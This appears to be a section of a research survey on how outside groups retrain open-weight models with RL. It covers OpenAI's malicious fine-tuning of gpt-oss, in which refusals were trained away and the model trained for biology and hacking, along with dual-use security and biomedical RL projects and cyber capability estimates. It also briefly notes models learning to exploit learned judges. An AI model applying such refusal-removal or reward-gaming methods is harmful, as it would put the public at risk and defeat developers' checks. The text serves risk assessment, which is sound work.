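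Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, describe a model from Cognition, which makes coding agents. Cognition built it on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, SWE-1.5, but refined the RL method and scaled the infrastructure to provide about 100 times as much compute for RL. An intermediate checkpoint scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, but overthought problems and checked its work too often. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE 1.6*, report that Cognition repeated the post-training from scratch to make the released model more pleasant to use.

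This comparison is better than most because it holds the pretrained model constant. But Cognition changed both the method and the amount of compute, and it compared two post-trained models, so the 11% doesn't measure how much RL added to the original weights. Cognition's announcements also don't identify the pretrained model. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* linked earlier models in Windsurf, Cognition's code editor, to Chinese open-weight models.

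Cognition disclosed that it built SWE-1.7 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It reported that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse because of human-rights concerns, and said it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be more trustworthy. In one surveillance scenario, Cognition found that Kimi K2.7 complied in all eight attempts and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. Eight attempts at one scenario don't establish how widely the new behaviour extends, but they show that outside trainers can add refusals as well as remove them.

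### Dividing the credit

The table puts these results together. Starting scores come from the trainer's own presentation, with important alternatives in brackets.

| Model | Starting model | Added training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Continued pretraining, SFT and RL | CursorBench-3 | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | As above | Terminal-Bench | 47.3% (Moonshot: 50.8%) | 61.7% |
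| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | As above | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% (Moonshot: 73.0%) | 73.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Similar stages, with harder tasks and text hints | Terminal-Bench | 47.3% (Moonshot: 50.8%) | 69.3% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | As above | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% (Moonshot: 73.0%) | 79.8% |
| Tenet | Kimi K3 | RL with LoRA | LAB | 10.8% (Mercor: 14.9%; Artificial Analysis: 26.7%) | 19.7% |
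| Tenet | Kimi K3 | As above | LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Tenet | Kimi K3 | As above | APEX-Agents, corporate law | 58.8% (Harvey's harness: 67.5%) | 74.0% |
| Tenet | Kimi K3 | As above | Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| Harvey's acquisition-review model | GLM-5.2 | SFT on its own attempts, no RL | Criteria met in acquisition reviews | 46.1% | 60.1% |
| SWE-1.6 preview | Same pretrained model as SWE-1.5 | Revised RL with more compute | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-1.5's score | 11% higher |
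| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 | Further training, partly for trustworthiness | One surveillance scenario | Complied 8 of 8 times | Refused 8 of 8 times |

Tenet gives the best estimates for RL alone, about 6 points on each of the two outside agentic benchmarks. Its 9-point gain on LAB may also be mostly due to RL, but different organisations measured the two scores. RL can therefore still produce useful gains on a model that has already had extensive post-training. INTELLECT-2's RL barely improved QwQ-32B, but it covered mathematics and programming, in which Alibaba had already trained the model thoroughly. Kimi K3 probably had more room to improve on legal work with hundreds of documents.

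Composer 2's published scores don't allow a similar estimate of how much of its 25-point gain came from RL. Cursor's results table includes Kimi K2.5 and the finished model but no checkpoint from between continued pretraining and RL. RL certainly contributed something, because Cursor's plot shows CursorBench scores rising steadily during that stage.

Even a score for the missing checkpoint would not fully separate the gains from continued pretraining and RL. Cursor's experiment with a smaller Qwen model suggests that part of the gain from RL depends on the continued pretraining before it. To measure that dependence, Cursor would need to train a second copy of Kimi K2.5 with RL but no continued pretraining, which would be very expensive at a trillion parameters.

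Another team could measure the effect of a training stage by repeating the training of a fully open project, such as INTELLECT-3, without that stage. This would be cheaper than running the same test on Composer 2.5, whose training outsiders can't repeat exactly because Cursor has not disclosed the data it used.

These comparisons also don't measure how much better a user could do with the original model by making more attempts or writing a better prompt. Tenet's published results don't show how often Kimi K3 would pass a LAB task if it had ten attempts, or a prompt explaining what the marking schemes usually require. Harvey attributes the improvement largely to more detailed answers and better citations, and a good prompt might achieve some of that without training. The best-of-K scores in Cursor's report rose during RL, but they compare Composer 2 with earlier stages of its own training.

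### Testing for dangerous skills

The main results these companies published don't include any test of whether training made the model better at hacking or at helping with biological weapons. Cursor's additional tests cover areas such as ambiguous instructions, code quality and user interruptions, and Harvey's cover legal and financial work. Cognition's surveillance test comes closest, but it measures willingness to help rather than ability.

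Tenet's omission is easy to understand, since drafting contracts has little to do with either danger. But a coding agent's ability to find faults in an unfamiliar codebase, run commands and recover from errors is also useful to an attacker. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, and when Cursor ran it on GPT-5.4, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks. Composer 2.5 scores at least 18 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on that benchmark, but the total score doesn't show whether its security skills improved. Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own product, so outside researchers can test how it behaves there but can't examine its weights or training checkpoints.

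## OpenAI's test of hazardous training on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in two hazardous fields, biology and hacking, and measured how capable it became. Cursor and Harvey left out this kind of test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The training raised the model's biology scores substantially, though mostly for reasons other than new skill, and made almost no difference to its hacking scores.

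### The assumed attacker

A worst-case estimate depends on who does the training. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the finished one much further. To simulate this adversary, the team used the RL software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models and OpenAI's most effective techniques, though few real attackers would have either.

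The researchers expected improvements in particular skills rather than a big jump overall, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL on a wide range of tasks. They did further RL on a nearly final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and used the model's highest reasoning setting throughout.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate a rough upper limit on what someone could extract from a closed model by getting around its safeguards.

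The team also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. None could browse the web in these tests, so the team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

The framework also covers AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did no MFT for this. They considered gpt-oss far from the High level and thought a little more training was unlikely to make it a much better agent.

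### Biology

The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they used RL to improve its answers to biology questions and its use of a web browser. They added exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts on this task.

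OpenAI's own tests covered four areas. Where the expert baseline is the 80th percentile of expert scores, a model has to score higher than four out of five experts to reach it.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Result after MFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | One point above o3 |
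| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished protocols that experts had used themselves | 80th percentile of 12 PhD-level experts | Below the experts and o3 |

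SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, helped run four more tests, which covered dangerous pathogens, standard laboratory methods, problems in virology experiments, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average across these tests, the trained model performed about as well as o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

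The trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and scored slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was significantly ahead of the other open models even before MFT. The protocols in that test were not online, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the lead.

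Much of the improvement during training came from the model becoming willing to answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, while the trained model scored higher than the experts. The zero does not measure what the released model knew, because it resulted from refusals. Wallace and colleagues therefore also tested a version that no longer refused but had no biology training. They attribute most of the biology model's improvement to the loss of refusals and to the browsing tool.

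Someone could get much of the benefit of browsing without any RL, since OpenAI had trained the original gpt-oss to use a browser and anyone can connect it to one. That benefit is real, but it shouldn't count as a skill that MFT created. Browsing aside, the hardest test of the biology training was protocol debugging, where the model still fell short of the experts even after practising on material made for the purpose.

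The team also had the model answer each multiple-choice Tacit Knowledge question several times and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise its score.

OpenAI had also cut the biology data from several of gpt-oss's pretraining datasets by about half. To see whether this had made the model worse at biology, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. After the same training against refusals, the two performed about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology.

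The experiment does not fully support that inference. Halving the amount of ordinary biology text is different from removing the few documents that explain something dangerous, and OpenAI had also filtered out hazardous material. Elsewhere in the paper, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might add more than RL could, but they did not test this.

### Cybersecurity

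For hacking, the team used capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system or program to retrieve hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges from school, university and unclassified sets, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. The model worked in a terminal with standard security software and could browse the web, except for sites with solutions.

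The final tests also included five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete several steps in sequence. OpenAI classed four of them as easy and one as medium, and none was as complex as a real company's network.

MFT seemed to raise the score on professional CTFs slightly, but the change was within the confidence intervals. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the cyber ranges, all the models, including o3, scored 0% unless the researchers gave them hints.

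Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons. Browsing and the removal of refusals had helped most in biology, but in these tests browsing rarely helped and the original gpt-oss never refused a task. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with security and came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, ignoring hints, or giving up on a promising approach and guessing. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agentic work, so the researchers were not surprised that extra practice on CTFs did not fix these problems.

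The scoring may also have hidden some improvement. The confidence intervals for the cyber results are for pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If training doubled the model's per-attempt success rate on a challenge from 20% to 40%, its pass@12 on that challenge would rise only from 93% to 99.8%. MFT could therefore have had little effect on the reported score while making the model much more reliable on challenges it already sometimes solved, which would matter to an attacker who gets only one chance at a live system.

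To bring out more ability, the team also trained the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3 and had it propose several next actions and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated how far repeated attempts could take the model, using this formula:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds and $\alpha$ reflects how similar the attempts are. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the usual one for pass@k. A smaller $\alpha$ means further attempts tend to fail on the same challenges. The researchers fitted this curve to their scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

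A number this large implies that the model keeps failing the same challenges. If it solved 20% of the challenges at the first attempt, for instance, seven independent attempts at each would be enough to solve more than 75%. For the required number of attempts to be 367, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.31, which makes 367 attempts equivalent to about six independent ones.

The estimate is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call it naive. They point out that a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines may be able to make hundreds of attempts. But that many failures on someone else's network would probably attract attention.

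### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR, which published its own account, saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run of MFT on o4-mini. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

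METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted 9, but the figures in METR's own table add up to 8:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

One recommendation that METR counts as only partly addressed could explain the difference, if OpenAI counted it as adopted.

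The review improved the study. An early version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' abilities, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI says the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and that in response it tested stronger harnesses and added a protocol-debugging test whose questions had not leaked into training data. It also lists three recommendations marked highly urgent that it did not carry out.

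METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would put a model at the High level. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

The missing thresholds matter because the margin in biology may have been small. METR describes o3 as close to High, and in earlier testing o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. The trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Its shortfall on protocol debugging is therefore much of the evidence that it stayed below High, and without the thresholds an outsider can't tell how large that shortfall had to be.

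METR conducted the review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

### Retraining and re-release by a legitimate firm

In a footnote, METR mentions a case that the study excluded, in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download the improved model and would only need to remove its refusals, if it had any. METR was not asked to consider whether an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed could make gpt-oss dangerous, even by accident.

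This gap is serious because the study's estimate of risk depends partly on the attacker having a limited budget. When a firm publishes its retrained model, the attacker gets training that someone else paid for. The firm may also have laboratory data and specialists that no attacker could easily obtain. Wallace and colleagues recognise that training for ordinary science or defensive security could also increase dangerous skills, but they tested only what one adversary could do with one budget.

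Other developers already build on open weights and publish the result. Prime Intellect did so with INTELLECT-3, though that is a general reasoning model and not an example of the danger. A series of such releases, each building on the last, could take a model's capabilities well beyond anything its original developer tested.

To cover this case, a developer would have to estimate what a company could achieve with proprietary data and a much larger budget. That estimate would cost more than OpenAI's study and would depend on guesses about data the developer doesn't have. The alternative is for each firm that retrains a model to test it again before publishing the new weights.

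### What the study could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case for several reasons. Their training data was fairly small and uneven, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their harness was also simple. Other researchers had improved results by having one agent plan the work and delegate parts of it, and specialised security software might have helped further.

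OpenAI also did not apply MFT to the other open-weight models, because it lacked the capacity to train them all. If gpt-oss is only slightly ahead of those models when it alone has had the extra training, its real lead is probably smaller still, and so is the risk that its release added. The study also did not measure how dangerous the existing models could become. An attacker who trained Kimi K2 might have got more from it than OpenAI's results suggest.

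Low marginal risk is also a weak guarantee when many developers rely on it. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, but a series of them can add up to a large increase in risk. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for comparing its model with a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without external oversight. METR and the other reviewers provided some scrutiny, but they had no say in the release.

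The first version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The 2026 conference version concludes instead that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The results support that conclusion for the tests used, most of which measured harmless skills that an attacker would also need.

### Why Composer 2 gained more

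OpenAI's cyber training produced no clear gain, while Cursor's training added 25 points to Kimi K2.5's score on CursorBench and 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench. Both companies used RL on a capable open-weight model in an environment with a terminal. The projects differed in several other ways:

| | gpt-oss cyber training | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier post-training | Extensive RL, including agentic tasks | Training in reasoning, coding and tool use |
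| New RL tasks | 264 challenges | Number not disclosed, no task used twice |
| Continued pretraining | None | A large amount, mostly code |
| Harness | Basic terminal and browser | Cursor's own product, in both training and testing |
| Compute | Assumed attacker budget in seven figures | About three times the base model's, by Cursor's estimate |

Wallace and colleagues favour earlier RL as the explanation, and this fits INTELLECT-2, where more RL barely improved the already well-trained QwQ-32B. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot AI had also trained Kimi K2.5 as an agent before Cursor started training it.

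The small number of tasks is a more convincing reason. The model probably learned little from many of the 264 challenges, since it already did well on the school-level ones and may never have solved the hardest. OpenAI has not named its training algorithm, but with any method that compares rollouts on the same task, the model learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail.

Harvey's Tenet falls between the two projects. Harvey used about 1,750 environments, nearly seven times as many as OpenAI's 264 challenges, and gained about 6 points on each of two outside benchmarks. Some developers now use far more tasks. Thinking Machines Lab trained a recent model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. These projects differ in too many ways to show how gains grow with the number of tasks,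 but 264 tasks is very few by current standards.

Continued pretraining probably helped Cursor as well, as its experiment with a smaller Qwen model suggests. OpenAI briefly tried imitation training for hacking, which didn't help, but it didn't try training the model on a large body of security text. An attacker could do that without inventing tasks or graders.

Part of Composer 2's apparent gain came from learning to work in Cursor's harness, which was unfamiliar to Kimi K2.5, since Kimi K2.5 scored lower there than in Moonshot AI's own tests. OpenAI had less room for this kind of improvement because it had already trained gpt-oss to use tools and tested it with similar ones.

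Cursor also seems to have spent more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could. DeepSeek's base model cost about $6 million. If Kimi K2.5's base cost the same, Cursor's training, with three times as much compute, would have cost about $18 million. Cursor is thus an example of the well-funded legitimate company that OpenAI left out of its threat model, though Cursor has kept Composer 2's weights private.

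The tests also differed. CursorBench resembles the work that Composer 2 trained on, so it shows gradual progress. A model that fails every cyber range can improve a good deal and still score 0%, and pass@12 on the CTFs can hide gains in reliability.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI's cyber gains were small mainly because it used too few tasks and too little additional training, and partly because its tests were insensitive. Nobody has yet trained gpt-oss on thousands of varied security tasks while changing nothing else, which would settle the question. Until someone does, the result is better evidence about one modest training set than about the model's limits.

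### Applying the result to 2026 models

The study is still a useful measurement of gpt-oss-120b, but even that model's worst case may have become worse since August 2025. Its weights are still available, and outside trainers now have better harnesses, more free environments and more published experience with agentic RL.

Newer open-weight models start from a much higher level of ability than gpt-oss-120b. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that in July 2026, Artificial Analysis scored gpt-oss-120b at 24 on its index of general ability and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling at 41. Inkling trailed the best Chinese open models.

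gpt-oss failed because it mismanaged its time, misused tools and stopped too early. Developers have since worked hard on these general weaknesses. Meta, for example, advertises that its small Muse Glimmer model can diagnose a failed tool call and try again. A model that can already finish long tasks will succeed at more security challenges before any special training, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. Training on the same hacking tasks could therefore produce a larger gain in 2026 than it did in 2025.

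OpenAI's later work shows that training for hacking can improve a stronger model's abilities. In August 2026, the company introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a closed model based on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to find unknown vulnerabilities and write exploits. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI says the model outperforms both GPT-5.6 Sol and the earlier GPT-5.5 Cyber on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser.

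Some of that improvement may again come from greater willingness to comply. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of OpenAI's set of sensitive security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard version of GPT-5.6 with its safeguards on. Help Net Security gives no ExploitGym scores, and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would need to exclude refusals to show how much skill the training added. OpenAI placed both models at the High level in cybersecurity, one below Critical. The training therefore did not move the model up a level, but the model was already at High, and gpt-oss had been far below that.

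The decision to leave out self-improvement also needs reconsidering for newer models. Wallace and colleagues thought incremental training was unlikely to make gpt-oss a much better agent. Cursor has since trained Kimi K2.5 further to produce Composer 2.5, raising its Terminal-Bench score by at least 18 points. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, which is only one part of AI research, but a developer of a comparable open model could no longer assume that outside training would add little.

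### Tests of later open releases

Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classifiers fine-tuned from gpt-oss, so the original study had already covered the underlying model.

The closest successor to OpenAI's test comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which in July 2026 released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing for Inkling and a smaller version. The company ran its own evaluations of dangerous knowledge and misuse, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case capabilities,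 using a framework it credits to OpenAI. Among the outside organisations, FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI had used the same marginal standard a year earlier, when existing models were much weaker. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that matching existing models is not enough to make a release safe. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores did not reflect.

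The Tribune reported in November 2026 that customers could at first use and fine-tune Thinking Machines Lab's next model, Inkling 2 Small, only through Tinker, the company's hosted training service. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete. Testing before publication gives testers a chance to stop a release, but a week leaves little time to retrain a model and study the result.

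Meta did less testing on Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it released in August 2026 for use on personal computers. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, reports chemistry and biology scores for the model as released. Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on SecureBio's virology test and 80.2% on a version of ProtocolQA, while Kimi K3 scored 48.0% and 81.9%. Meta concluded that the model was unlikely to enable new threats, since larger open models scored higher.

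Meta inferred a cyber risk of "moderate or lower" for Muse Glimmer because the model is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating. It did not base the rating on tests of Muse Glimmer itself, and the model card describes no adversarial fine-tuning. The inference is reasonable for Muse Glimmer as Meta trained it, but a weaker model that anyone can retrain may become better at a particular skill than a stronger one was when Meta tested it.

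In October 2026 Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because others can modify the weights, and that it met the company's release criteria. This training makes the released model behave better, but outsiders can remove its refusals with further training. It therefore doesn't show how capable they could make the model at hazardous tasks, which MFT was designed to measure. Meta would need to have retrained the model adversarially to find out, and Mint's report does not mention such a test.

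An MFT result would be especially informative for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI says K3 trails the best closed models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Harvey has already shown that an outside company can improve K3 at long tasks by training a small adapter. A test like OpenAI's, but with thousands of security tasks instead of 264, would show whether outsiders can also train K3 to be better at hacking.

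## Cyber and scientific skills trained by other groups

OpenAI trained gpt-oss for hacking and biology to estimate a worst case. Other groups run RL on open-weight models in similar fields to build useful tools, such as a program that finds security flaws before attackers do or an assistant for drug research. Many of these skills are dual-use, meaning they could also help someone cause harm.

### Models for security work

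The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) separates the effect of RL from that of earlier training. Cisco's Foundation AI group applied SFT and then RL to an 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, and tested the model before and after the RL stage.

| Test | What the model has to do | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-ATE | Identify attack techniques from a written description | 39.4% | 49.1% |
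| CTIBench-RCM | Match a reported vulnerability to the underlying type of weakness | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| CWE-Prediction | Predict the type of weakness | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Security | Answer multiple-choice questions about security | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 82.3% | 79.9% |

RL raised scores by 6 to 10 points where the model had to work out an answer from a description, and lowered them by about 2 points on recall and programming. The largest gains, 36 and 45 points, were on two tests unrelated to security that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. An 8B model is unlikely to have learned that much reasoning from security training, so the SFT checkpoint may have been failing for a simpler reason, such as giving answers in a form the scorer rejected. Some of the security gains could have the same cause.

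The three security tests on which the model improved are all classification tasks. None involves breaking into a system, so the scores don't show how much closer RL brought this model to the frontier models that can do so.

A model learning to find vulnerabilities in code can easily earn a reward by luck if it only has to say whether the code contains a known flaw. If half the examples contain flaws and the model guesses at random, about four rollouts in a group of eight will be right, and GRPO will give each of them an advantage of about +1. *VULPO* (2025) criticizes GRPO with a simple right-or-wrong reward because it can't distinguish a rollout that found the real flaw from one that reached the right answer for a bad reason.

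*From SFT to RL* (2026) compares several more detailed rewards. In the most elaborate, a language model writes a marking guide for each example from the known answer, and a judge model uses the guide to score the analysis. A rollout that names the right type of vulnerability can earn extra credit for locating it precisely and explaining it well. This gives the model being trained more to learn from, but it also brings back a learned judge, which that model can learn to exploit.

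Other projects train agents that explore a whole codebase. In *Antares* (2026), each GRPO rollout takes place in an isolated copy of a codebase, where the model can read files but has no network access and can't install anything. These limits make it safer to run many rollouts at once and confine the training to locating flaws. A program computes the reward from the model's actions and answer.

*Mastermind* (2026) uses RL to improve strategies for reproducing software vulnerabilities. A separate model, which the researchers leave unchanged, carries out the strategies. It uses CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. CyberGym's milestones provide partial credit, so a strategy that partly succeeds can score higher than one that makes no progress.

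Researchers have also applied RL to explicitly offensive security exercises. *Pentest-R1* (2025) uses two stages of RL for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) covers cryptography, one category of capture-the-flag challenge. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) covers gaining higher privileges on a Linux machine. These exercises all suit RL because a program can confirm success.

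### Chemistry and biomedicine

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, trained a 24-billion-parameter model called ether0 to design molecules and plan their synthesis. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes how FutureHouse alternated RL on verifiable rewards with distillation. The model writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text, such as CCO for ethanol. If a question asks for a molecule with two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, ordinary chemistry software can count the atoms in the answer. It would accept ethanol or dimethyl ether (COC), so the trainer doesn't need to list every correct answer.

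FutureHouse reports that ether0 can solve chemistry questions that models without reasoning often can't. It doesn't expect ether0 to do well at inorganic problems, such as generating crystal structures, because it trained the model mostly on organic molecules. The base model could call tools, but FutureHouse left tool use out of the training. FutureHouse released ether0's weights, benchmark data and reward functions, so other groups can train the finished model further and reuse the scoring.

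Biomni, a Stanford project, built the biomedical research agent Biomni-R0 on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. According to Featherless' *Biomni-R0-32B-Preview* (2025), the team used end-to-end RL in its own environment and tested the agent on ten biomedical benchmarks, including the diagnosis of rare diseases. The developers measured an overall score of 0.669, up from 0.346 for the base model. An 8B version scored 0.588, still higher than Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

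That increase is not all due to RL, because the team first trained the models to imitate successful work by Claude Sonnet 4. After RL, Biomni-R0 outscored Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that RL contributed something, although a model can also outscore its teacher by imitating only the teacher's best attempts. The ten benchmarks cover a wide range of work, but they are evidence of transfer only if some of them differ from the training tasks.

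*An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (2026) introduces ATHENA-R1, an agent trained with RL to consult biomedical tools when choosing a treatment. Its developers report that it answers drug questions and makes treatment decisions more accurately than existing models.

The other is a collaboration between Loka, AWS, Arcee and Prime Intellect, described in Arcee AI's *Teaching an Open Model to Do Science* (2026). The companies built one environment for gathering evidence with biomedical tools and another for working out what a protein does. They ran 21 training experiments and chose the configuration that did well in both. An earlier project had taught the same model only to classify relationships between drugs and proteins in abstracts, so this was a deliberate move from a single skill to broader research work. Both new environments still deal with evidence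 on a computer, and neither teaches the handling of physical samples.

### What an automatic check can cover

Code is the easiest of these subjects to train on because running it gives a quick and fairly reliable result. Parts of chemistry are nearly as easy, and laboratory work is the hardest.

| Task | How a trainer can score it | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in a test system | A program confirms the result | Whether it would work against a defended network |
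| Designing a molecule with a given formula | Software counts the atoms | Whether anyone can make the molecule |
| Answering a question from biomedical databases | A program compares the answer with a known one | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Growing cells or assembling DNA | Someone does the experiment and measures the result | Little, but each attempt is slow and costly |

In computational biology, which falls between code and laboratory work, an agent can write an analysis that runs without errors but is scientifically wrong. *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a Stanford course project, found that rewarding the scientific validity of each step led to more successful analyses than rewarding code that ran. But someone has to define validity and stop the model from exploiting the definition, which takes more expertise than writing a test for a program.

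Laboratory experiments are too slow to supply rewards at the usual scale. Harvey's Tenet needed more than 10,000 rollouts, a small number for RL. A laboratory that completed 100 experiments a day would need 100 days to produce that many results, and the expensive training hardware would sit mostly idle in the meantime. A trainer can instead reward answers to written questions about experiments, as OpenAI did with its protocol-debugging exercises. The model then gets better at explaining what went wrong, which may or may not help someone carrying out the experiment.

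### A rising starting point

An outside trainer's results also depend on the starting model, since a model learns nothing through RL from a task it never solves and gets no partial credit for. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how quickly open-weight models are improving at cyber work. In July 2026 it estimated that the leading ones were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

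AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the estimate on two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the four-months-older Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the result mainly reflects more routine skills.

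The second kind of test uses simulated networks. The best known, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has few such networks and a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of security skill.

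AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance. Its scores are therefore closer to an outside trainer's starting point than to what that trainer could achieve. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but well behind the strongest closed models.

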